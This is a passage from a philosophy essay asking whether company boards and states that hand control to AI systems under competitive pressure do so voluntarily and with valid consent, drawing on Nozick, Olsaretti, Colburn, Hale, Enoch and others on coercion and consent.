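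Someone might defend Nozick by saying that the prisoner doesn't choose to stay, because the door is locked. So suppose the guards unlock it and tell him truthfully that if he leaves, they will bring him back and a judge will rightly add five years to his sentence. He now has a choice, and he stays to avoid the extra years. By Nozick's test he still stays voluntarily, which is still hard to believe.

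A better defence is to admit that the prisoner is unwilling, but say that the test answers a different question. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, compares two pharmacists who each make a customer pay $50 for medicine he urgently needs. One runs a private business and charges a reasonable price. The other is a public employee who is supposed to give out the medicine for free but wants a bribe. Both customers have little choice but to pay, yet only the one who paid the bribe can reasonably demand his money back, because he already had a right to the medicine. Whether someone has acted wrongly and whether an agreement is binding therefore seem to depend partly on rights.

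Garnett thinks that people also use "coercion" to mean being subject to another person's will, which is bad but need not violate anyone's rights. One of his examples is a person in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below its market price, to a buyer who did not cause the poverty. Another is someone who leaves a religious community because the partner they love will otherwise end the relationship. Many people would call both cases coercive, and Garnett wants to explain why they are right. Like the kidney seller, Z's board has very few options, but it is less clear that the board is subject to anyone's will, since its rivals want nothing from it.

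When successionists say that humanity could choose its successor, they might mean only that nobody's rights would be violated in the process. Nozick's test could support that claim. But if they mean that people would be willing, the test can't show that, just as it can't show that the prisoner likes being in his cell. Sutton hopes for voluntary change, and it would be odd to say that his hope had been fulfilled in a world full of directors who had reluctantly handed over control.

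A successionist also cannot use this kind of voluntariness as independent evidence that a handover was legitimate. Olsaretti argues in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) that a rights-based definition of voluntariness underlies libertarian defences of the unregulated market. According to Wysocki, Cohen objects that such defences are circular. If people are unfree only when someone violates their rights, then by definition nobody is unfree in a market where everyone respects rights, so their freedom gives us no new reason to approve of the market.

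Wysocki, drawing on Olsaretti, adds that we can't apply the rights without some ordinary idea of a voluntary choice. If someone takes your computer without asking and pays £10 a week into your bank account, he has not hired it from you, because you never agreed. We need to know whether you agreed before we can tell whether he respected your rights. Similarly, Z's board may have had the right to put AI in charge only if the shareholders gave it that authority, which depends on what they agreed to.

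### Whether the law does the compelling

Until now we have mostly assumed that no one is exerting the pressure on the boards. Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia, disputed this view of markets in 1923. Owning a factory means being able to keep others out, and the police will remove anyone who ignores the owner. Because people need what others own, owners can demand something in return for access. Workers can also put pressure on owners by refusing to work. Hale called all of this coercion. He thought that transferring a factory from its owner to public officials would change who exercised the coercion but would not reduce it.

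Hale was writing about an industrial economy, but we can extend his reasoning to AI. A company can lawfully put an AI system in charge only if the law allows it, and it can profit from doing so only because courts enforce its contracts and protect its property. If a legislature required human control of companies, Z would no longer have to choose between AI and bankruptcy. The directors may talk about the market as if it were the weather, but people made its rules and can change them. (This is less true of rival armies. No legislature stands above two states and decides whether their generals may use AI, so the pressure between them does not come from law in the same way.)

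In *Are Markets Coercive?*, Zwolinski (2026) replies that Hale's argument proves too much. In his summary of the paper, he points out that the state protects your right to keep your kidneys as well as your property. If enforcing a right to exclude people is enough for coercion, you coerce a dying patient when you decline to donate a kidney. Every other use of an enforceable right would also be coercive, and we could no longer use the word to pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism.

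Hale used "coercion" as a description and said that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, so his argument gives us no reason to think anything was wrong with how the boards reached their decisions. It does show that people are responsible for the rules that produce the pressure. For Nozick, this would make the boards' choices non-voluntary only if those people had no right to make the rules or leave them as they are.

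Zwolinski also rejects the libertarian definition. He thinks it will persuade only people who already accept libertarian ideas about rights, and that it can't explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly, since neither involves "coercion" by that definition. He would rather admit that markets are coercive and ask how much that matters. The answer depends on whether people have alternatives, whether their vital interests are protected and whether power is dispersed. Coercion therefore matters a great deal in a company town, and often much less in a competitive market with a decent safety net.

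This suggests that the judgment about Z should be a matter of degree. If its staff can easily find other work, the pressure on Z may be no more troubling than the pressure on any failing business. It is more troubling if AI is replacing people everywhere and there is no other work to find. Z's rivals could have the same legal rights in both cases, so both would get the same result under Nozick's test.

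### When a rival has no right to race

Nozick's test can also imply that Z's handover was not voluntary. So far we have assumed that A had a right to hand control to AI. Suppose instead that A's system has a serious chance of doing great harm to people who never agreed to the risk, and that A has no right to expose them to it. A then had no right to hand over control, and doing so left Z with worse options. By Nozick's standard, Z's handover was therefore not voluntary, even though A threatened nobody and took nobody's property.

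If a courier company wins customers by making its drivers run red lights, a competitor might start doing the same to avoid going bankrupt. The first company had no right to endanger pedestrians, so by Nozick's test the competitor does not act voluntarily. This doesn't make the competitor innocent if one of its drivers hits someone. The test applies even if nobody violated the competitor's rights, because it depends on whether other people had the right to act as they did, not on whether they wronged the person who now has to choose.

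People impose some risk on each other all the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick thinks that if you have a right not to be treated in some way, you may forbid others to treat you that way unless they compensate you. This might allow risks that people insure against, such as car accidents. It is much harder to see how a company could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed them or left humanity permanently without control over its future.

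A might also say that its risk was justified. Vallentyne, in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, distinguishes between infringing a right and violating it. You infringe someone's right if you cross the boundary it protects without suitable authorisation, such as their permission, and you violate it only if you also have no conclusive justification. For example, lightly striking someone infringes their rights, but may not violate them if it is necessary to save millions of lives. A could argue that it had to hand over control before a more reckless company took the lead. If that is a conclusive justification, A has violated nobody's rights, though it may still owe an apology or compensation to those whose rights it infringed.

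But A's rivals can say the same about A. If each company's only justification for racing is that the others are racing, none of them is justified when they could all agree to stop. A company that refuses such an agreement, or never looks for one, has a weak claim that it had to race. Whether real developers could reach one is partly an empirical question, and we can't use Nozick's test to judge Z's case until someone has answered it.

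Z's directors may not be able to tell whether they are acting voluntarily. Suppose that A imposes an acceptable risk if it spent years testing its system, and a wrongful one if it skipped the tests. Either way, Z loses the same customers, and its directors hold the same meeting, give the same reasons and sign the same papers. By Nozick's test, they act voluntarily if A did its testing and non-voluntarily if it didn't, and they may have no idea whether it did.

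## The view that a choice with no acceptable alternative is not voluntary

Z's directors could tell for themselves whether their choice was voluntary if that depended on what they faced and why they acted, rather than on whether a rival had done its testing. Aristotle took that approach with the captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nozick's test counts the captain's act as voluntary, since a storm cannot violate anyone's rights. But it would be strange to say that the captain gave up the cargo willingly.

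Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, calls an act compulsory only if the person contributes nothing to it, as when the wind carries him somewhere. A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm does contribute, because he moves his own arms and could have kept them still. Aristotle calls this act "mixed". In the abstract, nobody throws goods away voluntarily, but any sensible captain will do it to save himself and his crew. Aristotle concludes that the act is more like a voluntary act than an involuntary one, because people always act in particular circumstances, and in these the act is worth choosing.

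Aristotle discusses the storm alongside a tyrant who threatens to kill a man's parents and children unless he does something shameful. Both cases raise the same difficulty for him, though only the tyrant threatens anyone. He also thinks that people can deserve pardon for doing wrong under pressure that nobody could withstand. But he adds that there are some acts that perhaps nobody can be forced to do, and he finds it absurd that anything could have "forced" Alcmaeon, in a play by Euripides, to kill his mother. By the same reasoning, a board that feared bankruptcy might deserve pardon for putting AI in charge of its company's research, but hardly for selling a system that it expected to kill people.

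### Olsaretti's definition

Calling the captain's choice "mixed" places it somewhere between willing and unwilling. Under Olsaretti's definition, the choice is non-voluntary, because the captain throws the cargo away for lack of an acceptable alternative. In *The free market, force and choice*, Olsaretti (2004) says that libertarians are wrong to assume that people who have options must be choosing voluntarily, and wrong to object only to coercion, since other ways of forcing people are troubling for some of the same reasons.

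Daisy's desert city and Wendy's fenced one show that having more options is not enough to make a choice voluntary. Cutting a hole in the fence would make Wendy freer, but her staying was already voluntary because she likes it there. Ten more paths into the desert would give Daisy more options, but she would still be staying because every path was fatal. She needs a road with wells along it so that she could survive leaving. Similarly, a law that guaranteed every company the right to refuse AI control would not help a company that refusal would ruin.

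The standard of acceptability has to be objective, or people could make their own choices non-voluntary by being fussy. Colburn gives the example of a man who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink. If his opinion settled the matter, he would drink champagne non-voluntarily at every party and would not be responsible for choosing it. Similarly, directors who cannot bear to run the second-largest company in their market may sincerely feel that they have no choice, but second place is an acceptable alternative.

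### The reason for handing over

Under this definition, a choice is involuntary only if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. Suppose Daisy falls in love with her city. The desert is still deadly, but she now stays voluntarily, because she would stay even if she could leave safely. In another example, from Colburn, a robber threatens a bank manager called Grace with a gun that she believes is empty, and she opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. The gun is actually loaded, so she has no acceptable alternative, but she acts voluntarily because that isn't why she opens the safe.

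The same pressure can therefore produce both voluntary and non-voluntary handovers in a single market. Imagine three companies that would all go bankrupt if they kept human control. The first board hands over control because it expects to get rich. The second shares Sutton's hopes and is proud to make way for AI. The third dislikes the idea but sees no other way to keep paying its staff. Only the third board acts non-voluntarily, and an outsider could not tell which board that was from the companies' accounts.

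Outsiders would have to rely partly on the directors' own account, which the directors have reasons to distort. They will want to seem bold if the handover goes well and desperate if it goes badly. A board may also be divided, with two directors welcoming succession and three fearing bankruptcy. Neither Olsaretti nor Colburn says whose reason would count as the board's, but one could ask whether the vote would have passed without the fear of bankruptcy.

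Hyams (2019), in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, describes two tests that Olsaretti offers for whether someone chose an option for lack of an acceptable alternative. The first is whether they found the option very attractive or worth choosing. The second, meant for mixed motives, is whether they would still have chosen it if they had had an acceptable alternative. When the directors of our two companies say they would have kept human control if their rival had, they are in effect claiming that, by the second test, they gave it up for lack of an acceptable alternative.

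To apply the tests to the two payoff tables, suppose that a payoff of 0 means ruin and that every other payoff is tolerable. A company in the assurance game hands over control only to defend itself, so its handover is non-voluntary. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that thinks its rival will probably keep human control has an acceptable alternative and turns it down for profit, so it acts voluntarily.

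The prisoner's dilemma is harder to judge if the rival has already handed over control. The company can no longer get the payoff of 4, so it follows to get 1 instead of 0. It would gladly have gone first, but that is not why it acts now. Similarly, someone who plans to rob a bank next week can still be forced at gunpoint to rob it today for somebody else. On Olsaretti's definition, the company that moves first acts voluntarily and the one that follows probably does not. The two may be equally greedy, so acting non-voluntarily does not show that a company has good character.

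Uncertainty also complicates the assurance game, because a company that keeps human control then faces a risk of ruin rather than certain ruin. With the original payoffs, it hands over control only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so, and few people would call a risk of ruin above one half acceptable. But suppose joint control is worth only 2.25 instead of 3. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps control, keeping control is worth 2.25*p* and handing it over is still worth *p* + 1. The company then hands over control whenever *p* is below 0.8, so it does so whenever it sees a risk of ruin above one in five. People who start businesses often accept worse odds than that, but a government might reasonably call a one-in-five risk of conquest unacceptable.

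Hyams objects that Olsaretti's second test does not specify which acceptable alternative to imagine. The directors might have turned down AI control if the alternative were a market in which both companies kept human managers, but not if it were survival as a small firm with modest profits. We cannot require that they would have preferred AI control to every alternative we can imagine, because we can always imagine a better one, and so no choice would ever be voluntary. The obvious candidate is the option that competition took away, in which both companies kept human managers. Choosing it seems sensible, but needs a justification that the test does not provide.

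### How bad the alternative has to be

Losing market share, going bankrupt and losing a war differ greatly in seriousness. Colburn says an option is unacceptable only if it involves a loss so serious that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear it. He counts losses to the person choosing and to anyone whose well-being she treats as her own. If a company's market share falls from 40 to 25 per cent but it stays profitable, its loss is far below this threshold, however much richer its rival becomes.

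Bankruptcy may or may not be an unacceptable alternative, depending on whom it affects. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies will hardly notice if one of them fails. The owner of a family firm may lose her house, and her staff may live in a town with no other employer. On Colburn's view, it also matters whether the directors care about the staff. Suppose two boards have nothing personal at stake, but one treats its employees' well-being as its own and the other is indifferent to it. The caring board may act non-voluntarily while the indifferent one acts voluntarily, even though the same people would lose their jobs. This makes sense if we want to know whether the directors were willing, but it doesn't help the staff, who were not consulted.

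Military defeat can mean death or occupation for millions of people, which is much worse than bankruptcy, so states have the best claim to lack an acceptable alternative. But the claim depends on which war a state expects to lose. A government that might lose control of a fishing ground is more like the company with a shrinking market share than like Daisy. And if AI control of the army could itself end in disaster, the government may have no acceptable option at all. Its handover could still be non-voluntary, because the definition depends only on whether the alternatives were acceptable and whether that was why the government chose as it did.

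Timing also affects whether a choice is voluntary. Colburn considers a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol because continuing would kill him. Colburn argues that the drinker still quits voluntarily, because he decides about one drink at a time, and one more drink is unlikely to kill him. A company might similarly hand over one kind of decision every few months, starting with prices, then hiring, and finally strategy. It could have survived a few more months without any one of these steps, though it could not have refused them all indefinitely. By Colburn's reasoning, each step may be voluntary, whereas a company that had to hand over everything overnight or close would act non-voluntarily. Slow handovers would then look much more willing than sudden ones, even though the company ends up giving AI the same control and may like it no better.

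A company can also lose its alternatives through its own earlier choices. Aristotle compares a man who has ruined his health by ignoring his doctors to someone who has thrown a stone and can't get it back, though it was in his power not to throw it. Suppose a company dismisses its human researchers to save money, and a few years later finds it can't compete without giving its AI system the final say. It has no acceptable alternative, so on Olsaretti's definition its handover is non-voluntary. But the earlier dismissals were voluntary, and Aristotle would hold the company responsible for the position they left it in.

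### Alternatives that are morally unacceptable

Colburn limits unacceptable options to those that would seriously harm the chooser or people she cares about. Without this limit, he argues, many good deeds would be non-voluntary. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond jumps in because letting it drown would be unacceptable. If that made the rescue non-voluntary, the swimmer would deserve no praise for it.

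The limit has an awkward consequence, which Colburn accepts. Carlos takes a farm job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides because he would otherwise starve, so he acts non-voluntarily. Then he gets the chance to grow coca for the drug trade in good conditions, but turns it down because he thinks it wrong. He is still exposed to the same pesticides, but Colburn says he now works on the farm voluntarily, since he had an alternative that would not have harmed him. Colburn adds that there may be other reasons to improve Carlos's working conditions. In her reply, Olsaretti rejects the limit and argues that the moral character of people's options should affect whether they choose voluntarily.

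This dispute matters for a developer who says, "We had to hand over control before someone more reckless did." Suppose the developer would have survived in second place and acted only to protect the public. On Colburn's account, it acted voluntarily and may deserve praise if its judgment was sound. Olsaretti's view allows that it acted non-voluntarily, because the alternative was morally unacceptable. Colburn's view has the advantage that the developer can't both claim credit for a brave decision and say it had no choice.

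### Mistaken beliefs about rivals

Colburn points out that Olsaretti's definition is partly subjective, because people act on what they believe. Hilda acted non-voluntarily when she opened the safe for a robber whose empty gun she thought was loaded. Likewise, a board acts non-voluntarily if it hands over control because it wrongly believes that its rivals have done the same and that refusing would ruin it.

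A mistake about one's situation, like Hilda's, makes a choice non-voluntary, but a mistake about what counts as acceptable, like the champagne drinker's, does not. Suppose one board wrongly thinks that its rival has handed over control to AI and will drive it out of business. A second board knows that its rival has not handed over control, but thinks that any fall in its own share price would be a catastrophe. Both boards say that they had no choice, but by Colburn's reasoning only the first could be right.

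Colburn concludes that people need good information as well as acceptable options to choose voluntarily. Companies that let inspectors confirm that humans were still in control could correct rivals' false fears that they had handed it over to AI. But he acknowledges that better information can also have the opposite effect, because it may reveal that an option someone thought acceptable is not. If inspectors found that a rival had secretly handed over control, a board that had felt secure might do the same because it saw no acceptable alternative.

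Olsaretti agrees in her reply that beliefs matter, but asks whether we are justified in counting some kinds and not others. Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable shows why this is hard to settle. A board that accepts it may hand control to AI because it thinks keeping human control is pointless. In one sense this is a belief about the board's options, like Hilda's belief about the gun. But the claim is about the long run, and the company might do well for decades under human managers. If the directors dismiss those decades as worthless because they will end, they look more like the champagne drinker.

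### The patient who will die without surgery

Suppose a surgeon tells you that you will die within a day unless she operates, and you agree because you have no acceptable alternative. Olsaretti's definition seems to make your choice non-voluntary. Yet you can obviously give valid consent, and it would be absurd for the surgeon to decline to operate because you could not reasonably say no. Wilkinson (2015), in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, calls such treatment the "decisive counter-example" to the idea that having no acceptable alternative is enough to create a serious problem with consent.

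*The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery*, a review of interview studies and similar research, found that many patients felt their options were illusory, including patients who needed emergency surgery or had cancer. One patient said, "There is no choice". Feeling this way does not mean that their surgeons operated without permission.

Wilkinson thinks a lack of options can invalidate consent only if other people's coercion caused it. A cancer patient who must choose between unpleasant treatment and death can validly consent to the treatment. Someone who donates a kidney because an assailant will otherwise kill him cannot validly consent, though his options are just as narrow. *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People* takes a similar view of people who sell a kidney out of desperation, and holds that only agents, not circumstances,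 can wrongfully coerce anyone. Wilkinson accepts that a person may not know what caused her lack of options, and so may not know whether her consent is valid. Z's directors had the same difficulty with Nozick's test.

The philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards, whom Wilkinson discusses, offers another explanation. People often dislike something in itself but want a package that includes it, such as a dreary job with a good salary. A board might likewise dislike AI control but prefer AI control and survival to human control and bankruptcy. This shows that reluctance alone cannot invalidate consent. But Hilda also prefers opening the safe to being shot, and parents of a kidnapped child prefer paying the ransom to losing the child. Everyone who gives in to a threat prefers the package on offer, so that preference cannot be enough to make a choice voluntary.

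A defender of Olsaretti could better reply that the patient validly consents, but that this does not refute the definition. Olsaretti developed it to decide when people must bear the bad consequences of their choices, which is a separate question from what they have permitted others to do. The patient's consent means the surgeon does not wrong him by cutting him open. But suppose the operation leaves him unable to walk, and officials refuse him a wheelchair because he chose the operation. That seems unfair, and the natural explanation is that he had no acceptable alternative. A patient who took the same risk to make his nose slightly straighter would have a weaker claim to a wheelchair, though perhaps not a hopeless one.

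Z's board could be in a similar position. By signing the contract, it may validly permit a supplier's AI system to run Z's research, so that the supplier is not trespassing when the system takes over. But someone who gives permission because they have no acceptable alternative need not accept every loss that follows. If the handover goes badly, the fact that Z chose to hand over control doesn't mean the government may refuse to help it. Nor could a successionist tell the directors that they have no right to complain about what they lost.

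If non-voluntary choices can be valid consent, then showing that Z's board acted non-voluntarily does not show that its agreement was void. Some writers are less willing to separate voluntariness from valid consent. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* applies much the same definition to heroin users who join a study that supplies the drug. Some may find life on the street unbearable and abstinence impossible, and so believe that taking part is their only option. The paper has no evidence about how users actually decide, but argues that researchers should not assume their consent is voluntary. One reason to worry more about the study than about surgery is that the researchers want something from the participants, whereas a surgeon operates for the patient's benefit. A company selling AI systems is closer to the researchers in that respect.

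Hyams doubts that voluntariness can explain who should bear the losses from a choice. He notes that Olsaretti shapes her idea of a voluntary choice around her judgments about responsibility in particular cases. If we say that someone is not responsible because she acted non-voluntarily, we are partly repeating the judgment we started from. This resembles Cohen's complaint that libertarian defences of the market are circular. A defender of Olsaretti can point to the idea that some losses are too great to expect anyone to bear, which we can understand without first deciding who should bear which losses.

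Hyams also describes a woman who stays in a home she likes, in a county with rare earthquakes, because moving somewhere safer would be costly. She seems to stay voluntarily, yet if an earthquake destroys the house, it would be harsh to refuse to help her because she chose to live there. Olsaretti can agree. She holds that people should bear the bad consequences of a choice only if it was voluntary, and she does not have to hold that they should bear them whenever it was. For the same reason, a board that gladly hands control to AI does not automatically lose every claim to help.

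Preventing a choice may not help the chooser, even when the choice is non-voluntary. Radcliffe Richards imagines police who stop the parents of a kidnapped child from making a deal with the kidnappers, on the ground that their consent would be invalid. The parents already had few options, and the police have taken away the best one. A rule that stopped only Z from handing over control would do much the same to its directors. But a rule that applied to every company would restore the alternative that Z's directors wanted most.

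### What people call being forced

Much of this argument relies on our reactions to cases, which may depend on more than the chooser's options. In *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, Phillips and Knobe (2009) tested this with Aristotle's example of a ship in a storm. They randomly gave 52 people at a North Carolina shopping mall one of two stories in which a captain can save his ship only by making it lighter. In one, he throws his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and in the other, he throws his wife. Participants rated their agreement that the captain "was forced" to do this from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife, although the storm and the danger to the ship were the same.

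In a second experiment, 56 people read about a doctor whose chief of surgery orders him to prescribe a drug. In one version, the doctor dislikes the patient and does not want her cured, but knows that the drug will cure her. In the other, he likes her but knows that the drug will kill her. He obeys in both. Participants' average rating for whether he was "forced" was 4.9 when the drug cured the patient and 2.9 when it killed her. Another 60 people rated whether he "did not really have the option" of refusing, and the averages were 5.5 and 2.9, respectively.

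Phillips and Knobe suggest that people call someone forced when all the other options seem closed, and that an option seems more open when it is the morally right one. Keeping your wife on board is so clearly right that it always remains an option, whereas keeping the cargo hardly seems worth considering. They offer this explanation tentatively, and care more about the general claim that moral judgments influence judgments about freedom. A later paper, *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, notes that moral judgments similarly influence whether people think someone acted intentionally or caused an outcome.

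These were small experiments, and the stories differ in more than the morality of the act. Drowning a person is a far greater loss than sinking cargo, and someone else suffers it. The doctor's story is better matched, but participants may have assumed that hospital rules do not require anyone to obey an order to kill. The cargo story's average of 4.6 is only a little above the scale's midpoint, which suggests that people were about as undecided as Aristotle. Since Phillips and Knobe asked whether people were forced, and not about consent or who should bear the consequences, their results cannot show whether Olsaretti's definition is correct.

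These experiments do give us a reason to be careful about saying a board "had no choice", because that may express a moral judgment as well as describe the market. Two people could agree about every payoff and still disagree about whether the board was forced, because one of them thinks handing over control was wrong. Nobody in the experiments was asked about companies or AI, but if the pattern holds there too, people who are horrified by AI control will tend to say the boards could have refused, and people who see little worth keeping in human control will tend to say they had to go along. Each side would then tend to make the judgment that helps the other, because successionists are the ones who need the handover to be voluntary.

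## The view that consent depends on who receives control and on the options compared

Nozick's test concerns the people who narrowed the board's options, and Olsaretti's definition concerns the options that remained. On a fourth view, we also have to ask who receives control, because the same fear can lead a person to make one agreement that is valid and another that is not. When a board hands over control, the recipient is the AI system, its developer, or both.

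### The bodyguard's fee

Enoch introduces the problem with a case in which Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy. If Badguy demands money and Goodguy pays him, the money does not become Badguy's, and if Goodguy signs a promise to pay, it does not bind him. But if Goodguy responds to the threat by hiring a bodyguard, he owes the bodyguard a fee, and the bodyguard may keep it, even though Goodguy would never have paid it without the threat.

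In an intermediate case, Badguy tells Goodguy to pay a bystander who knows nothing about the threat, and Goodguy does. Enoch is less certain here, but thinks the bystander's claim to the money is closer to the bodyguard's than to Badguy's.

The cases are puzzling because we tend to think consent either works or doesn't. If a man is too confused to understand what he is signing, his signature doesn't transfer his house, even to an honest buyer. If a threat invalidates consent in the same way, the bodyguard should have no better claim to Goodguy's money than Badguy has.

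People consent to deal with particular people, but Enoch shows that this does not fully explain why it matters who receives the payment. I can let one friend drive my car without letting another, so perhaps Goodguy agreed to pay the bodyguard and never really agreed to pay Badguy. But suppose Badguy texts Goodguy to pay the man standing over there, and Goodguy does. He has agreed to pay that man, whether the man is an innocent stranger or Badguy himself, yet only the stranger could have any claim to keep the money. We still need to know what about the recipient makes the difference.

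### Acting on invalid consent

Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, keeps the simple rule that coercion invalidates consent, whoever benefits. He says a threat invalidates consent if it is illegitimate and so strong that we could not reasonably expect the victim to resist. "Your money or I mock you!" is too weak to meet this test. A woman who tells her idle boyfriend to pay rent or she will leave him may be making a very powerful threat, but she is entitled to leave, so the rent he pays is hers. When a threat is both powerful and illegitimate, the person making it has in effect taken over a decision that belongs to the victim.

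Millum supports this with a case in which a thug forces a woman to give $500 to a man who knows nothing about the threat. The man puts the cash in his mattress. Once she is out of danger, she asks for it back. Millum thinks he should return it, and that the best explanation is that the money never became his.

But it can be permissible to act on invalid consent. Suppose the thug will beat the woman unless she sells her bike for $100. The buyer needs a bike to get to work and can't afford to give $100 away. He can give her the money, buy the bike, or walk away. She would prefer the gift, and he would prefer the sale. She can't reasonably accept a beating, and he can't reasonably afford the gift, which leaves the sale. Millum calls this a reasonable joint decision, one they would reach if each took the other's viewpoint as seriously as their own. The buyer may therefore go ahead, even though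 her consent is invalid. A rich buyer with no use for a bike could not rely on this argument, because he could easily give her the money.

Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, objects that requiring a joint decision is too demanding. To adapt his example, suppose the woman manipulates the buyer into a purchase that is much worse for him than the beating would be for her. They have not made a joint decision, but he doesn't wrong her by buying the bike. Whether he wrongs her depends on how he treats her interests, not on how she treated his. Kiener also thinks a joint decision looks very much like valid consent under another name, because the victim asks for something, the recipient does not control her choice, and her request releases him from a duty.

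A further problem is that a joint decision could explain why the bodyguard may take Goodguy's money, but it less easily explains why Goodguy owes it to him. Once the bodyguard has stood at the door all night, Goodguy can't refuse to pay on the ground that he was afraid when he hired him. Millum could reply that Badguy never controlled Goodguy's decision to hire a bodyguard, since he didn't ask for it. That seems right, and it matters for the two boards because a company that hands control to AI does not ask its rival to follow.

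### What the recipient offers

Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, judges consent by the options the recipient offers. A victim's consent is valid if her options include all those the recipient has a duty to offer and exclude any autonomy-reducing options he has a duty not to offer. The bodyguard has no duty to protect Goodguy for free, so he may offer protection for a normal fee. But Badguy has a duty to let Goodguy keep his money and stay unharmed, and he has taken that option away.

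Kiener also describes three ways a recipient can invalidate the victim's consent. The recipient can make the threat himself or help someone else make it. He can also exploit a threat that someone else has made. Kiener imagines a thug who will beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo, and a tattooist who charges her five times the usual price because he knows how frightened she is. Her consent to the tattoo is valid, but her consent to the price is not, because the thug never demanded that she overpay. Finally, the recipient can refuse to end a threat that he could easily end. If the thug is a great fan of the tattooist's work and would back down after one phone call from him, a tattooist who won't make the call can't rely on her consent.

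A developer could exploit a race in a similar way. Suppose a frightened board needs an AI system to run its research for as long as its rival uses one, and the developer insists on a contract that makes the arrangement permanent, which surviving the race doesn't require. If we treat the race as coercion, Kiener's reasoning suggests that the board validly agreed to let the system run its research, but did not validly agree to give up control permanently.

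Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, find a difficulty for Gerver in cases where the threatener only wants to hear the victim say yes. Their argument also works with property. Badguy will beat up Goodguy unless Goodguy agrees to give his car to his neighbour, but doesn't care whether the neighbour takes it. The neighbour overhears this, tells Goodguy to say yes, and promises to leave the car where it is. The neighbour has now offered Goodguy every option he should, so Goodguy's consent seems valid on Gerver's account. But it would stop being valid if the neighbour insisted on taking the car. Bajaj and Tomlin compare this to telling someone they may borrow your car on Tuesday so long as they don't borrow it on Tuesday.

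Gerver denies that the consent in such cases is valid, but Bajaj and Tomlin don't see how her conditions allow that conclusion. Enoch worries instead about the order of explanation. He reads Gerver as using what the recipient may do to explain whether the consent is valid, when the validity of the consent should explain that if consent is a power to permit things.

### Consent that weakens a duty

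Bajaj and Tomlin themselves hold that a person under severe coercion can give at most partially valid consent. Such consent weakens the recipient's duty without removing it, so the recipient may act only if he also has a compelling reason, such as saving the victim from harm.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the neighbour's duty not to take Goodguy's car has a weight of 10, Goodguy's coerced consent reduces it to 4, and the reason to save Goodguy from a beating has a weight of 6. If Badguy will beat Goodguy unless the neighbour actually takes the car, the neighbour may take it with Goodguy's consent, because 6 is more than 4, but not without it, because 6 is less than 10. If Badguy only wants to hear Goodguy say yes, taking the car does not save Goodguy from a beating, so the remaining duty of 4 forbids it.

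A board could be in a similar position if its investors would leave unless it announced that AI was in charge. If we counted this pressure as coercion, a developer who knew that the announcement was enough would have no compelling reason to take real control.

Bajaj and Tomlin think the remaining duty matters even when the recipient is permitted to act. The neighbour who takes the car to save Goodguy does the right thing, but still wrongs him to some extent and should regret it. They compare the neighbour to a friend who promises you that he won't worry your parents while you are travelling, whatever he hears. If he learns that you are in serious danger and tells them, he acts rightly and in your interest, but he still breaks his promise.

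Kiener disagrees about whether the recipient wrongs anyone. If the victim asks for the tattoo to escape a beating, and the tattooist has no other way to help, she can't reasonably resent him or demand an apology. The same seems true of the neighbour. Goodguy would be more likely to thank him than to expect an apology. Bajaj and Tomlin developed their view mainly for sexual cases, where some wrong much more plausibly remains. Their view is less convincing for cars and money.

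Another objection is that their view gives victims too little control. Goodguy may want to tell his neighbour, "I agreed, and you did me no wrong", but on their view he can't make that true. They reply that the usual view also limits victims, because it doesn't let them say, "I agreed, but you still wronged me", which some might prefer to say.

Partial validity doesn't solve the puzzle about the bodyguard either. As Enoch points out, Goodguy's consent to pay the bodyguard is entirely valid. Goodguy owes the whole fee, and the bodyguard has nothing to regret. Bajaj and Tomlin could say, as Millum could, that Badguy did not coerce Goodguy into hiring anyone. Their view would then explain the bystander's case, but they would need a different explanation for the bodyguard's.

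### One thing rather than another

Enoch's solution is that people always consent to one thing rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative. He compares consent to preference. Someone with a toothache prefers going to the dentist over continuing to suffer, but not over never having had the toothache.

Goodguy likewise agreed to pay Badguy rather than take a beating. That was a sensible choice, and he might even be proud of it. But he never agreed to pay rather than keep his money and stay unharmed. Whether his consent is valid depends on which of these comparisons matters, and Enoch says that depends on what Goodguy was entitled to from the person receiving the money.

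| Who receives the money | What Goodguy had a right to from them | Did he agree to pay rather than have that? |
|---|---|---|
| Badguy | To keep his money and stay unharmed | No |
| A bodyguard | To keep his money and go unprotected | Yes |
| A bystander who doesn't know about the threat | To keep his money and face Badguy | Yes |
| A bodyguard working with Badguy | To keep his money and stay unharmed | No |

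Goodguy's right not to be threatened by Badguy holds against Badguy but not against the bodyguard. Between Goodguy and the bodyguard, the threat is part of the circumstances, like an approaching flood. But if the bodyguard is working with Badguy, Goodguy's right to be left alone holds against them both.

The account also explains how one payment can have different consequences for different people. Goodguy can't ask the innocent bodyguard for a refund, but he can sue Badguy for the bodyguard's fee. Badguy can't defend himself by saying that Goodguy agreed to the fee, since Goodguy never agreed to pay it rather than live without the threat.

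Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, would reject Enoch's verdict on the innocent bystander. Dougherty argues that consent is invalid if a person gives it because they believe they would or might otherwise suffer an illegitimate penalty. This holds whether or not the recipient caused the fear or knew about it, because the victim's will is equally unfree. Dougherty admits that this is hard on recipients who act in good faith. The argument is less of a problem for the bodyguard, since Badguy is not threatening to punish Goodguy for failing to hire the bodyguard.

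A more general difficulty is that we can't use Enoch's account to judge whether consent is valid until we know what people owe one another. The answer is clear in the Badguy case, but people who disagree about AI often disagree about this too. They can at least use the account to see what they need to settle.

### What the boards agreed to

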